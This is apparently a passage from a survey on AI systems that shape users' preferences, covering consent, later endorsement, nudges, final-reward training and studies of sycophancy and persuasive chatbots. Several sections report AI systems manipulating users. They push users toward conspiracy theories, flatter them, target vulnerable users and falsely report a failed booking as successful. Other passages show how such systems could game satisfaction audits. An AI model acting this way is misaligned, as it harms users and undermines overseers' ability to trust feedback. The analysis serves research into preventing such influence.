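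Lock-in can also mean stopping someone from discovering a new interest. Carroll and colleagues imagine a cooking game in which a player shares a kitchen with a robot. She cares about the score and likes delivering plates, but has no interest in fetching onions. Doing a job makes her enjoy it more, and delivering one onion would take her halfway to caring only about onions. At one point she passes the onions and could help the score by carrying one back with almost no extra effort. A robot serving her initial preferences has a reason to block her way, because delivering the onion would make her want to spend less time on plates.

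A consent rule might not cover this, since blocking her leaves her preferences unchanged. The designer could extend the rule so that the robot needs permission to prevent a change as well as to cause one. The robot would then need a drift forecast to know that she was about to change.

Carroll and colleagues adapt the case of Derek from an example in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Nothing is obviously wrong with Derek's initial preferences. His greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he never gets started. His AI assistant could motivate him, but once he was living as a poet, he would hate it and rate it −10 at every step. An assistant optimizing the initial-reward objective would still make him a poet and keep encouraging him indefinitely.

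A drift forecast leads to the same advice, because Derek would keep his ambition to be a poet if left alone. Carroll and colleagues judge this outcome undesirable, though they accept that readers may disagree. Derek said he was willing to be unhappy, so his unhappiness alone doesn't show that his consent was defective. But he may not have considered that he would stop wanting to be a poet. The assistant could raise this before he starts, and if he still says yes, his consent is about as well informed as it could be. It could also promise to stop whenever he asks. That would spare him years of unwanted encouragement, but it would let the later Derek overrule the earlier one.

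Some changes are hard to judge beforehand, no matter how good the forecast is. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that certain experiences teach a person something he couldn't have learned any other way, and also change what he cares about. Her examples include having a first child. A man can know that most parents like him are glad they had children and still not know what being a parent would be like for him. Their gladness also reflects preferences that parenthood gave them, and he is deciding whether to acquire those preferences. Ashton and Franklin connect Paul's idea to changes in meta-preferences, where a person's standards for judging his own tastes might change as well.

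Paul suggests that the user could decide by asking whether he wants to discover what life after the change is like. He can answer this beforehand, but his answer is closer to consenting to a method than to approving of the person he will become. Few people would need this argument to decide whether to watch a film about clocks. It seems more relevant to forming a close attachment to an AI companion, which may be unlike anything the user has known and may change what he wants from other people.

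### Asking to be refused later

In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her become healthier and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that and help her order fast food. Her first request is a Ulysses contract, named after the hero who had his sailors tie him to the mast and ignore his orders while he listened to the Sirens. Prior endorsement allowed the system to change someone in the earlier cases, but here it allows the assistant to refuse Alice something she later wants.

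There is a good case for holding Alice to her first request. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people often plan to wait for a better reward while both rewards are distant, then take the lesser one once it is within reach, even though they have learned nothing new. If Alice's later request follows this pattern, she saw the choice more clearly when she made the first. But she might have been less calm then, perhaps because of a health scare, and asked for something far stricter than she needed.

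Alice's choice of contract can give the assistant some evidence about this. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) distinguishes people who expect temptation, and so want ways to bind themselves, from people who are unsure about the future, and so want to stay flexible. If the assistant offered both kinds of instruction and Alice chose the binding one, she probably expected to be tempted. People who don't foresee the problem are unlikely to choose either, so the lack of a contract doesn't show that someone would be happy to give in.

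Even with a binding instruction, the assistant must work out why she has changed her mind. She may be hungry, or her doctor may have told her that the diet is no longer necessary. In Carroll and colleagues' version, the developer has trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health achieves this better than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up truly satisfied with a routine of unhealthy eating. She might order the same burger in the same words in all three cases, but the assistant should probably set the contract aside only if her doctor has said she no longer needs the diet.

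Alice can settle some of this when she makes the contract. She could require the assistant to wait a day before acting on a change of mind, which would handle most changes caused by hunger, and she could add an exception for medical advice. A delay would not protect her from the assistant's influence, because she would be just as content with the burger the next day. She could tell the assistant to ignore any change of mind it had caused, but then someone would have to determine the cause.

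Influenced Bob similarly asks the system to keep showing him conspiracy theories even if he stops believing them. Since he and Alice both gave their instructions before any change of mind, timing alone can't justify holding Alice to her instruction but not Bob to his.

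## Asking after the change, and the circularity this creates

A person who gives instructions in advance hasn't yet lived with the result. A designer could instead ask him after his preferences have changed. Later endorsement is his judgement then that the change is acceptable or good, and he makes it using the changed preferences.

The best argument for asking users after the change is that they then know what it is like. Suppose a cooking assistant suggests stirring peanut butter into tomato soup. The cook thinks it sounds revolting but tries it anyway, and makes it every week from then on. Her first verdict was a guess about a flavour she had never tasted, and an assistant that deferred to it would have kept her from a soup she loves.

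In this case her standard may not have changed. She always wanted a good soup and was wrong about what would make one. Hausman (2022) gives another example of this kind of error in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*. In *Hamlet*, Gertrude drinks wine without knowing it is poisoned, which is a mistake by her own preferences. When someone has only corrected a false belief, she judges by the same standard as before but with better information, and it is hard to see why anyone would prefer her earlier judgment.

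Waiting can also help when the person's way of evaluating things does change. L. A. Paul argued that people can't know what parenthood is like until they become parents. Carroll and colleagues give a similar example, in which clickbait pleases a user at first but leaves him disillusioned with everything the feed recommends. Over one or two steps, a system will show him clickbait if it scores its choices by his initial preferences or by the preferences he would have had if it had shown him only ordinary news. If it scores them by the preferences he ends up with, it will show him the news, because only the disillusioned user gives clickbait a low score.

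### "Better off, as judged by themselves"

Much of the debate about later endorsement concerns nudges in settings such as cafeterias and pension plans. In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that institutions steer people by arranging their choices, without forbidding anything or changing the incentives much. A cafeteria might put vegetables within easy reach and sweets out of the way. They answered the charge of paternalism by saying they wanted to make people better off "as judged by themselves", but didn't settle whether this meant people's judgment before the nudge or after it.

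The economist Robert Sugden questioned in 2017 whether people really want others to nudge them towards healthy living. Sunstein replied by distinguishing three kinds of case. In the first, people already have a clear preference and the nudge helps them satisfy it, as a satnav helps a driver who knows where she wants to go. In the second, the nudge helps people overcome a self-control problem. In the third, people would be content with the results of more than one nudge, or the nudge shapes the preferences by which they later judge it. Sunstein accepted that the test doesn't pick out one right answer there without further work.

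Sugden disputed this defence in a published reply. One of his main objections to such tests comes from earlier work with Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux, and Hausman illustrates it with the example of Mary, who is nearly diabetic. She takes a second helping of chocolate mousse on Tuesday night and regrets it on Wednesday morning. She had no false beliefs about the mousse, and she chose correctly by the preferences she had on Tuesday. An adviser who calls her choice a mistake must appeal to some other ranking, such as the one she would have if she reasoned flawlessly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden describe this as imagining a perfectly rational agent trapped inside her. Behavioural economists have found that people often construct their preferences while choosing, so there may be no such ranking to discover.

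This objection applies to the second category, and it also weakens the case for later endorsement. Mary's regret on Wednesday is also a preference she has at a particular time. It may well be wiser than her preference on Tuesday, since she now feels sluggish and has a headache, but it isn't wiser just because it came later.

Sunstein's third category matters most for AI systems that change what people want. Hausman's example is a retirement plan. Most employees stay in the plan if their employer enrols them automatically, but many never join if it doesn't. Many employees have no fixed view about pensions and form one when the question comes up, so they might judge themselves better off whether the employer nudged them towards saving or away from it.

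In *As Judged By Themselves* (circulated in 2019, published in 2025), L. A. Paul and Sunstein examined choices where people would be content either way. Carroll and colleagues read them as holding that a nudge is legitimate if the person is better off by her own judgement afterwards. Fabian and Dold, in *Agentic preferences* (2022), read them in much the same way and object that this permits a stronger kind of paternalism, in which a policymaker could manipulate people on the grounds that it will be good for them and then cite their approval.

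Fabian and Dold's example is a proposal to give diners smaller plates. Its supporters said that large plates create an illusion that makes people take too much food, and that customers were just as satisfied with smaller ones. But other researchers have argued that diners judge how much it is normal to eat from the size of the plate. Smaller plates may therefore have put social pressure on diners rather than corrected an illusion. Nobody had established what the diners wanted beforehand or that they were making a mistake.

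This example is weaker than the objection it supports. Equally satisfied diners don't necessarily approve of the plates, which they may not have noticed. Fabian and Dold themselves call this assumed assent. A proper test would tell the diners why the plates were small and ask what they thought. Even then, the objection would stand against anyone who treats approval as sufficient. If approval is necessary but not sufficient, the nudge still has to pass some other test, such as Richard Pettigrew's requirement that people approve both before and after.

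Hausman points out two other ambiguities in the phrase "as judged by themselves." The person could be judging the outcome of the nudge or the experience of being nudged, and Hausman takes it to mean the outcome. It is also unclear whether the person must actually be better off or only believe that they are, as when someone is happy with a pension that is going to collapse.

He proposes judging nudges by general rules about prudent choices. Most people benefit from saving for old age, so an employer can enrol its staff in a pension plan without knowing what each of them truly prefers. This avoids relying on approval that the nudge created. But it works less well for choices that no such rule covers, such as whether to spend one's evenings on football or antique clocks.

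### The circularity problem

The debate about nudges suggests a general argument against relying on later endorsement:

1. A system's actions can change a person's cognitive state, θ.
2. Whether he endorses a change afterwards depends on θ as it is then.
3. So an action that changes him may also make him approve of the change.

This is the circularity problem. The word "may" is needed because the premises allow an action to change one part of θ while a person's approval depends on another. A music service could give someone a taste for jazz without affecting what they think about having their tastes changed. The argument therefore needs an example of an influence that does produce its own approval, and Bob's case is one, at least within the model. Experiments would have to measure how often this happens to real people.

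Suppose again that natural Bob scores each step of being left alone at 0, so that doing nothing totals 0. The totals for showing him conspiracy theories at every step depend on which Bob does the scoring:

| Who scores the steps | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −100 | −200 | −300 |
| Bob as he is at each step | −100 | 0 | +100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | +100 | +200 | +300 |

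After three steps, influenced Bob scores the whole episode at +300, including the first step, which he disliked at the time. An interviewer who met him only then would find a satisfied user. If the system had left him alone, the interviewer would have met natural Bob, who would have been glad that the system never showed him any conspiracy theories, so Bob would endorse either outcome after the fact.

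When a change produces its own approval, we can't use that approval to decide whether the change was good or bad. Anyone who thinks Bob's conversion was wrong, or that it was fine, needs another reason.

Asking about meta-preferences doesn't avoid the problem, because a recommender could manipulate those too, as Ashton and Franklin admit. The woman who disliked mushrooms scored secret influence at −15, which brought the total for covert exposure to −8. Suppose the recipe service also fills her feed with cheerful stories about people whose habits improved without their noticing. If she comes to score secret influence at −2 and her other scores stay the same, the total rises to +5, and she now approves of both liking mushrooms and how she came to like them.

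The service could ask what she thinks of her new tolerance for secrecy, but the same stories may have shaped that opinion too. Her answer to any further question of this kind would come from the same θ. The questions could still be useful if the service had changed only her tastes, because her views about secrecy would then be independent of what it did. A designer would have to find out how much of her thinking the service had influenced.

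### When the circle is vicious

Education also produces its own approval. A woman who hated algebra at school may be grateful for it at thirty, partly because the lessons changed what interests her. If producing approval were enough to condemn an influence, good teaching would be as bad as what happened to Bob. Diana, who welcomes her trainer's nudges once she has exercised, has the same scores as Bob, so the scores alone can't distinguish her case from his.

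One way to tell whether the circularity is vicious is to ask how likely the person would be to approve of the change if it had been bad for him. Suppose 80 per cent of people approve of changes that were good for them and 20 per cent approve of changes that were bad. Someone's approval then multiplies the odds that his change was good by four. If a system becomes so persuasive that 80 per cent approve in either case, approval is no evidence that the change was good. If the system applies the most persuasion when a change is bad for people, their approval might even count against the change.

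Algebra lessons do fairly well by this measure. Many people take them for years and conclude that they were a waste of time, so approval isn't guaranteed. Bob's case does badly, because everyone in the model who sees the conspiracy theories ends up wanting more of them. Diana's approval is just as certain, so it is just as uninformative. Someone who sides with the trainer must rely on something else, such as the benefits of exercise or a wish Diana had before she started training.

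Feedback that the influence doesn't control also helps a person judge the change. Fabian and Dold describe someone who wants to become an astronaut, loves her course in astrochemistry and keeps finding excuses to skip the gym. If her failure to train depresses her, the ambition may suit her and she may need a different sport. If it doesn't bother her, a research job on the ground might suit her better. Whoever encouraged her to become an astronaut didn't choose these reactions, so they provide some check on the encouragement. An assistant that supplies a person's news, entertainment and company leaves fewer checks of this kind.

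Fabian and Dold also separate education, which engages conscious reasoning, from nudges, which usually work on quick, instinctive responses. This may explain part of the difference between a maths teacher and a hidden advertiser. But a conspiracy video can engage conscious reasoning too, by presenting a long argument built on selected facts. Someone who has followed every step may be especially confident in his approval of the change it caused in him.

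The measure has a serious limitation because it needs a way to tell good changes from bad ones that doesn't depend on approval. Researchers could check the measure where such a way exists, for example by testing whether people approve equally of true and false beliefs that a chatbot has taught them. For a taste in films, there may be nothing else to check. Some people will say that approval is what makes a change of taste good, so it can't also be evidence that the change is good. That is plausible for the clock films, but in Bob's case it would mean that his conversion became good for him because it succeeded.

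### Training a system on later approval

So far the problem has been one of evidence, in that a person's approval may tell us little. It gets worse if a designer also rewards the system for obtaining that approval. If the system acts for H steps, and θ_H is the person's cognitive state at the end, Carroll and colleagues define the final-reward objective as maximising the average value of

U = Σₜ R_θ_H(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁).

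This objective scores every step by the person's final preferences, including steps that happened when his preferences were different. The rationale is that people generally refine what they want over time, so a retrospective judgement should be the best one available. But the system helps shape those final preferences. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the objective gives the system "carte blanche" to influence people, and they rate this objective the most susceptible to such influence of the eight they compare.

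The bottom row of Bob's table shows why. When the system adds up his reactions as they occur, converting him beats doing nothing only from the third step on. Under final reward, converting him is worthwhile even if the system acts only once.

An AI can influence a user's preferences without lying or even sending messages. In the cooking game, each dish needs three onions but only one plate, so a player who likes onions has more deliveries to enjoy. A robot trained on final reward may block the plates until a player who prefers them gives up and starts carrying onions. Her preference, θ, ranges from 0, when she enjoys only plates, to 1, when she enjoys only onions. Each onion she delivers moves θ halfway to 1, so three deliveries raise it from 0 to 0.875. She then values those three deliveries at 2.6 points in total. If she had kept to plates, she would have valued her single delivery at 1.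 The dish adds the same 25 points to the game's score either way, so the robot has gained only by changing what she likes.

A system can also time its influence so that the person who judges it will approve. Derek wants to be a poet, but hates it once he is one. Final reward doesn't protect him, even though the unhappy poet would give the assistant a low score. In Carroll and colleagues' model, the best policy is to push him into poetry at every step except the last and then do nothing, so that he returns to his original ambition in time to approve of the years he spent writing. A designer who relies on a single interview at a known date gives the system an incentive to shape people's preferences for that interview.

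A system can learn to influence users' preferences even if nobody gives it a model of how those preferences change. Carroll and colleagues note that, for a system learning from reward, users' changing preferences are part of the environment it must learn about implicitly. If certain messages make people easier to please a week later, training can reinforce those messages even if no part of the system represents users' preferences explicitly. Asking users afterwards can spare designers from forecasting how preferences will change, but when the answers become a reward, the system has to learn the equivalent of a forecast, which its designers may not be able to inspect.

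Something like this may already happen in chatbot training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a chatbot's responses, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the chatbot is trained to give responses that the second model predicts people will favour. People judge the responses after reading them, so a response can influence how it is judged. Carroll and colleagues suggest this could explain why chatbots sometimes flatter people, sound more authoritative than they should or hide information.

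They admit that the comparison is somewhat stretched. It treats each word or fragment of a word as a step that may change the reader's mind, and it assumes that readers start every response in the same state. The feedback also often comes from paid annotators, which gives the chatbot a direct incentive to influence them but only an indirect one to influence its users. The comparison fits better if a company trains its chatbot on ratings that users give at the end of a long conversation, because the chatbot has had time to influence how they rate it.

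### A limit on later regret

Kanwal and Tran give later endorsement a smaller role, as one of several limits on how a system may try to improve a person's well-being. Let τ be the trajectory, meaning everything that happens to the world, the person's preferences and his beliefs, along with what the system did. If T is the last step, the limit is

D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl.

D_refl measures how dissatisfied the person is with the trajectory, judged by the preferences he has at the end. It is high if he thinks some readily available revision would have been better. The tolerance ε_refl is the most dissatisfaction the designer will allow. Kanwal and Tran call this reflective endorsement, though the formula doesn't require the person to have reflected.

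A limit on dissatisfaction gives the system less incentive to change the person than a reward does, because once dissatisfaction is below the limit, the system gains nothing by making the person more enthusiastic. But if a plan would leave the person too dissatisfied, the system can meet the limit by changing either the plan or the person. An assistant that had made Derek miserable could stop encouraging him to write, or it could persuade him that misery is part of being a poet.

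The limit also doesn't protect Bob. After three steps of conspiracy theories, influenced Bob wouldn't revise any of them, so D_refl is zero and the system passes at any tolerance, just as it would if it left him alone.

Kanwal and Tran leave much of the limit unspecified and say that filling it in requires moral choices. They don't set the tolerance or say how to measure dissatisfaction. A designer could ask the person or infer it from his behaviour, but someone who keeps using a service may do so out of habit. They also leave open which parts of the trajectory he may revise. A user who can only choose between one conspiracy video and another may have no complaint, even if he would have preferred to watch none.

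Another gap is how to combine the different kinds of preference a person has at the end. Kanwal and Tran distinguish immediate wants, practical goals, commitments to being a certain kind of person, and general values. Alice might enjoy her burger and still think that her health matters more. Whether she counts as satisfied depends on whether the designer gives most weight to her immediate wants or to her values. The result also depends on when she is asked, as it did for Derek. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge this and suggest that a designer could require endorsement over a period, or add up regret over time with some discounting. Several interviews would be harder for a system to prepare for than one, but influenced Bob would pass them all.

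Their other limits protect Bob better. One prohibits systems that are expected to increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences. This would rule out false conspiracy theories, provided someone can reliably establish that they are false. It wouldn't rule out changing his tastes without making factual claims, as the robot did with the onions.

Another limits how far the system may move a person's preferences away from where they would have been under a baseline policy. If π is the system's policy, π₀ is the baseline and d measures the distance between two sets of preferences, the total

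Σₜ d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ])

must stay within a budget, and no single step may exceed a cap. With a small enough budget, the system couldn't convert Bob. But the baseline preferences are a drift forecast, so the limit brings back the comparison that asking people was meant to replace.

It also brings back the problem of choosing a baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right comparison for an educational system might be a human tutor, since a comparison with no teaching would count everything a pupil learned as influence. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person's existing path reflects addiction or discrimination. And because the formula compares averages, it can miss large changes. For example, a system equally likely to push someone to the far left or the far right could leave their average predicted politics unchanged.

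### Using approval as an audit

A company could also ask a sample of users what they think of how they have changed, and use their answers only to look for problems, not to train the system. Training would then not reward the system for getting users to say they approve.

Such an audit is most useful when people complain. A user who says that a service has made him someone he doesn't want to be has reached this view despite anything the service did to make him content. If many users say so, the company has a strong reason to investigate. Favourable answers are harder to interpret, because a system can produce approval without aiming at it. A recommender trained only to keep people watching may make them fond of what it shows them, and they will probably tell an auditor that they enjoy it. Keeping the answers out of training removes the incentive to cause approval, but the evidence is still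 circular because the change being judged may have produced the approval.

Users' answers can also influence the system through the decisions of the people who run it. For example, a company might test two versions of a video service. The first helps users find interests they had been looking for, and 80 per cent of those whose tastes changed are glad of the change. The second does the same but also gradually makes users less critical of the service, and 95 per cent are glad. If managers release the second version because of its higher approval, they have selected the one that influences the people judging it, even though no algorithm was trained on the survey answers.

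Repeating this could have much the same effect as training the system on approval directly. Carroll and colleagues make this point about recommenders that seem short-sighted because they choose one item at a time. Suppose such a recommender always picks the item with the highest predicted effect on a long-term measure, such as whether the user is still subscribed months later. The company deploys it, records what happens, retrains the predictor on the new data and deploys it again. Each round of retraining evaluates the current policy, and each new deployment improves on it. If the predictions are accurate enough, the process converges on the policy that reinforcement learning would find for the long-term measure.

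The same reasoning applies if the long-term measure is users' survey answers about their own changes. Carroll and colleagues caution that accurate predictions are hard to get, that users and content keep changing, and that real services filter and reorder what the predictor recommends. These complications may slow or weaken the process, and Carroll and colleagues say nobody has yet studied by how much.

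A company could reduce the risk by having outsiders run the survey and report back only whether a version passed. This still leaves some pressure towards approval, because engineers can keep revising a failed version until it passes, and a revision can pass by making users less critical. The outsiders would therefore need to know how many earlier versions had failed and what the engineers changed each time.

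## Experiments on whether approval can itself be influenced

Bob approves of his own conversion because Carroll and colleagues wrote the example that way. Only experiments can show how often real people approve of something because it has influenced them. Psychologists began running relevant experiments well before today's AI chatbots existed.

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. In some trials, the researcher then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had picked it. In three of the fifteen trials, the researcher used a card trick to hand them the rejected photograph instead. People noticed the switch immediately in only about 13 per cent of these trials, and in about a quarter by the most generous count. When they didn't notice, they often gave reasons for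 a choice they hadn't made. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, though the woman he had picked wore none. The researchers call this choice blindness.

In a 2014 study, Johansson, Hall and colleagues had people choose between the same faces a second time. People picked the face they had first rejected more often if it had been presented to them as their choice. This suggests that inattention or politeness doesn't fully explain why people accept the wrong photograph. Thomas Strandberg, Hall, Johansson and colleagues found something similar for politics in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018). They asked 140 people about political issues and secretly changed some of the answers to the opposite side. Participants corrected only about half of the changes. Their later attitudes moved towards the false answers, and the shift was still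 there a week later. The shift was considerably larger among people who had argued for the false answer than among those who had only confirmed it. A second experiment, with 232 people, gave the same results.

Asking users to explain why they endorse a change might screen out careless approval, but Strandberg and colleagues' results suggest that explaining an answer can also entrench it. A service that wrongly reminded a man that he had asked to like documentaries might even make him want to like them. However, these experiments deceived people about their past answers, which is different from gradually changing what they like. Participants also caught half of the changes to their political answers.

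### Advice that takes the user's side

Chatbots can influence people more openly, by agreeing with them. Researchers call it sycophancy when a chatbot agrees with or flatters its users too much. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how sycophancy affects people who want advice about a quarrel. The paper appeared in *Science* in 2026, but the figures here come from the 2025 preprint.

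The researchers first took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had voted against the writer in every case. On average, eleven AI models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of the posts.

Two experiments followed. In one, 804 people read about a dispute, imagined being the person who described it, and read an AI response that supported that person or didn't. In the other, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real dispute of their own with a chatbot set up to be sycophantic or not. The table gives the estimated effect of sycophancy on seven-point scales.

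| | Imagined dispute | Own dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the responses | +0.64 | +0.46 |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. A company that chose between the two chatbots by these ratings would therefore pick the one that left people surer of themselves and less willing to apologise.

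The experiments don't show that people gave higher ratings because their views had changed. They may have just enjoyed being agreed with. Either way, you can't tell from high ratings that the chatbot has affected the user's judgement.

There are two reasons to be careful about the size of that effect. Cheng and colleagues compared one chatbot with another, so part of the difference may come from the second chatbot making people less sure they were right. In the live conversations, participants described disputes that only resembled ones where outsiders had blamed the writer, so some participants may have been in the right.

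An obvious remedy is to warn people. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real dispute with a sycophantic chatbot. Participants saw either no label, a banner that only identified the chatbot as AI, a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or the same warning with a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

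The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The two warnings lowered trust in the chatbot, its perceived objectivity, and people's willingness to return to it by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. Neither warning reliably changed how right people thought they were or how willing they were to make amends.

The warnings may have had some effect on judgement. Ibrahim and colleagues decided in advance that 0.15 standard deviations was the smallest effect worth caring about. For the longer warning, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect on people's belief that they were right ran from −0.20 to +0.02, so a worthwhile reduction remains possible. The best estimate was −0.09, only slightly smaller than the fall in perceived objectivity. The evidence against a worthwhile effect on making amends is firmer, since that interval ran from −0.12 to +0.09. The experiment also had no group with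 an ordinary chatbot, so it can't show how much of the sycophantic chatbot's influence survived the warnings. Still, designers shouldn't assume that a banner is enough to make users' later approval trustworthy.

### Whether people notice

Ratings can also miss influence that doesn't involve flattery. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 people with stock market experience to rank three anonymised drug companies as long-term investments. The participants then discussed the companies with a chatbot and ranked them again. The researchers assigned the chatbot a ranking to argue for, rotating through all six possible orders, so moving towards its ranking was not evidence of having found a better answer.

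For half the participants, the chatbot connected its arguments to facts about them, such as their work, income and values. This changed how it framed the case for each company, but not the evidence it gave or the ranking it recommended. Among people who heard these personal arguments, 59.2 per cent changed their ranking, compared with 35.0 per cent of the others. The researchers also had the chatbot match its style of speech to some participants' personalities, but this had no reliable effect on rankings.

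Participants rated the chatbot on seven measures, including its trustworthiness, its intelligence and whether its ranking was right. The personal arguments made no detectable difference to any of them. Rahman and colleagues then tested whether the differences were small enough for the ratings to count as equivalent, and they were for every measure except likeability. But the researchers chose the threshold, 0.4 standard deviations, after collecting the data, and it is more than twice as large as any of the significant effects of the warning labels.

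The influence did show up in answers to an eighth question, in which Rahman and colleagues asked participants how much the chatbot had affected their decision. The average answer was 5.20 out of 7 with personal arguments and 4.46 without. So auditors who ask users only whether they like and trust a service could miss an influence that those users would have reported if asked.

Most of these people didn't undo the influence after noticing it, but they may have seen no reason to. All three companies were reasonable choices, and someone might welcome an argument that took their income into account. It is also unclear how deep the change went, because the personal arguments changed how people ranked the companies but had no detectable effect on how far their stated likelihood of investing moved towards the chatbot's recommendation.

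Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, looked for influence that people didn't recognise. They asked 278 people in the United States to imagine buying four products for a friend, including a camera and a dog leash. Participants rated each product after reading its description, and again after reading an AI summary of customer reviews and four actual reviews. Some read the summary first and others read the reviews first. The researchers had edited real Amazon summaries to create a positive and a negative version of each.

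The summaries moved people's attitudes in the expected direction by an average of 0.64 points on a five-point scale. When participants ranked the description, the summary and the reviews by how helpful they had been, they placed the summary above the reviews in only 15.6 per cent of cases. But the summary had moved their ratings more than the reviews had in about 27 to 28 per cent of cases. Wang and colleagues conclude that people underestimate how much the summaries influence them.

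This is suggestive, but helpfulness and influence are different. A shopper can know that a summary put her off a camera and still find the reviews more helpful, because they told her what had gone wrong with it. The researchers also hadn't planned this analysis, and its figures seem inconsistent. The reported percentage of cases where the summary had more influence is nearly the same as the percentage where it had more influence but people ranked the reviews higher. Taken literally, that would mean almost nobody recognised when a summary had influenced them more.

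The same experiment contains evidence that people can resist influence. Participants' rankings matched the more influential source in about two thirds of cases. When the summary and the reviews disagreed, people moved more towards the reviews, even if they had read the summary first. So the reviews could correct an opinion that came from an AI summary, at least when people saw both, which won't happen for a shopper who reads only the summary.

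### Satisfaction and regret in real conversations

Experiments like these last minutes, and the participants know they are in a study. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied ordinary use. The lead researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. They used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for cases where the chatbot might distort users' beliefs, take over their moral judgements or lead them to act against their own values.

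Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorting someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. The researchers also found signs that users had already formed distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and had already acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent.

Sharma and colleagues classified a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three harms had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

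When there were signs that the harm had occurred, users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave better ratings than average, but users who seemed to have acted or made moral judgements against their own values gave much worse ones. In the December conversations, some people sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Most of those who had adopted conspiracy theories or other false beliefs expressed no regret and went on believing them.

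This is roughly what one would expect from the circularity problem. Someone who has come to believe his neighbours are spying on him has no reason to mark down the chatbot that confirmed it, whereas someone who sends his girlfriend a bad message soon gets a reply that the chatbot doesn't control.

But the method partly creates this contrast. The classifier had no direct measure of users' values, so it used expressions of regret as one sign that a user had acted against them. Conversations selected for regret were likely to have poor ratings. The classifier would also miss anyone who acted against their values without realising it, or who never came back to complain. The results therefore show that some people come to reject an influence they had accepted, but not how common this is.

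The high ratings from users who adopted false beliefs are also hard to interpret because Sharma and colleagues don't report how users who learned something true from Claude rated their conversations. If those ratings were even higher, ratings would still be some evidence of which beliefs were good to acquire. The data also come only from users who chose to leave a rating, and each rating covers a whole conversation.

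The researchers tested whether training would pass on users' apparent taste for disempowering exchanges. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, had Claude produce 32 responses to each, and used a preference model, the kind that predicts people's judgements in RLHF, to choose among them. The chosen responses were disempowering about as often as Claude's responses in general. Anthropic had trained this model to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may have offset some of what users prefer, but choosing responses with it did not make disempowering answers less common.

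### Training a chatbot on its users' approval

A chatbot trained directly on thumbs up and thumbs down might do worse. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated this kind of training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. A language model played the users and rated the chatbot's replies, and the researchers repeatedly retrained the chatbot to produce more of what got good ratings.

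In one setting, simulated users told the chatbot about a problem, such as a temptation to take drugs. Some rated the chatbot well when it encouraged them to give in, and their descriptions hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on it. The rest preferred sensible advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise and encourage them, while treating everyone else properly.

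A satisfaction survey would probably miss this. More than a third of the time, a random sample of 50 users would include nobody from the vulnerable 2 per cent, and any vulnerable user it did include would say she was happy with the chatbot.

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the behaviour. Mixing in standard safety training had little effect, even when it made up three quarters of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings, but had a side effect in one where the chatbot was supposed to book tickets and the booking tool had failed. The filter stopped the chatbot from learning to tell users that the booking had succeeded, but it learned to talk them out of the trip instead.

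These results show what training can do when users' approval is easy to exploit. The researchers decided how the simulated users would respond, so the experiments don't measure how many real people would give that kind of approval. Most of the simulated users who rewarded encouragement wanted it from the start, so the chatbot exploited their preferences without having to change them.

Another setting is closer to Bob's case. The simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it and then rated the chatbot more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users took the harmful step. Here the influence did help produce the approval, but only because the researchers had written this enjoyment into the simulation. They call the setup unrealistic, though they argue that a chatbot might learn to find the few real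 users who would respond this way. They also tried longer interactions of up to ten steps, where one might expect more manipulation, but the training was unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly.

### Asking people to judge the change itself

In all this work on AI, people or simulated users rated an answer, a chatbot or a source of information. Later endorsement is a judgement about how the person has changed, and it can differ from those ratings. A woman might rate a chatbot highly but be dismayed to learn that it had hardened her against her sister, or find it tedious but be grateful for the new interest it gave her. The studies of choice blindness measured changes in people's attitudes, but they didn't ask participants whether they endorsed those changes.

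Part of the gap would be easy to fill. After the last questionnaire, Ibrahim and colleagues told participants that the researchers had assigned the chatbot its flattering stance. They could then have asked how participants felt about the chatbot's effect on their view of the dispute, and whether they wanted to revise their answers. If most people stood by their answers, it would suggest that learning about an influence does little to weaken it. If many changed their minds, endorsement given after an honest explanation might be more useful.

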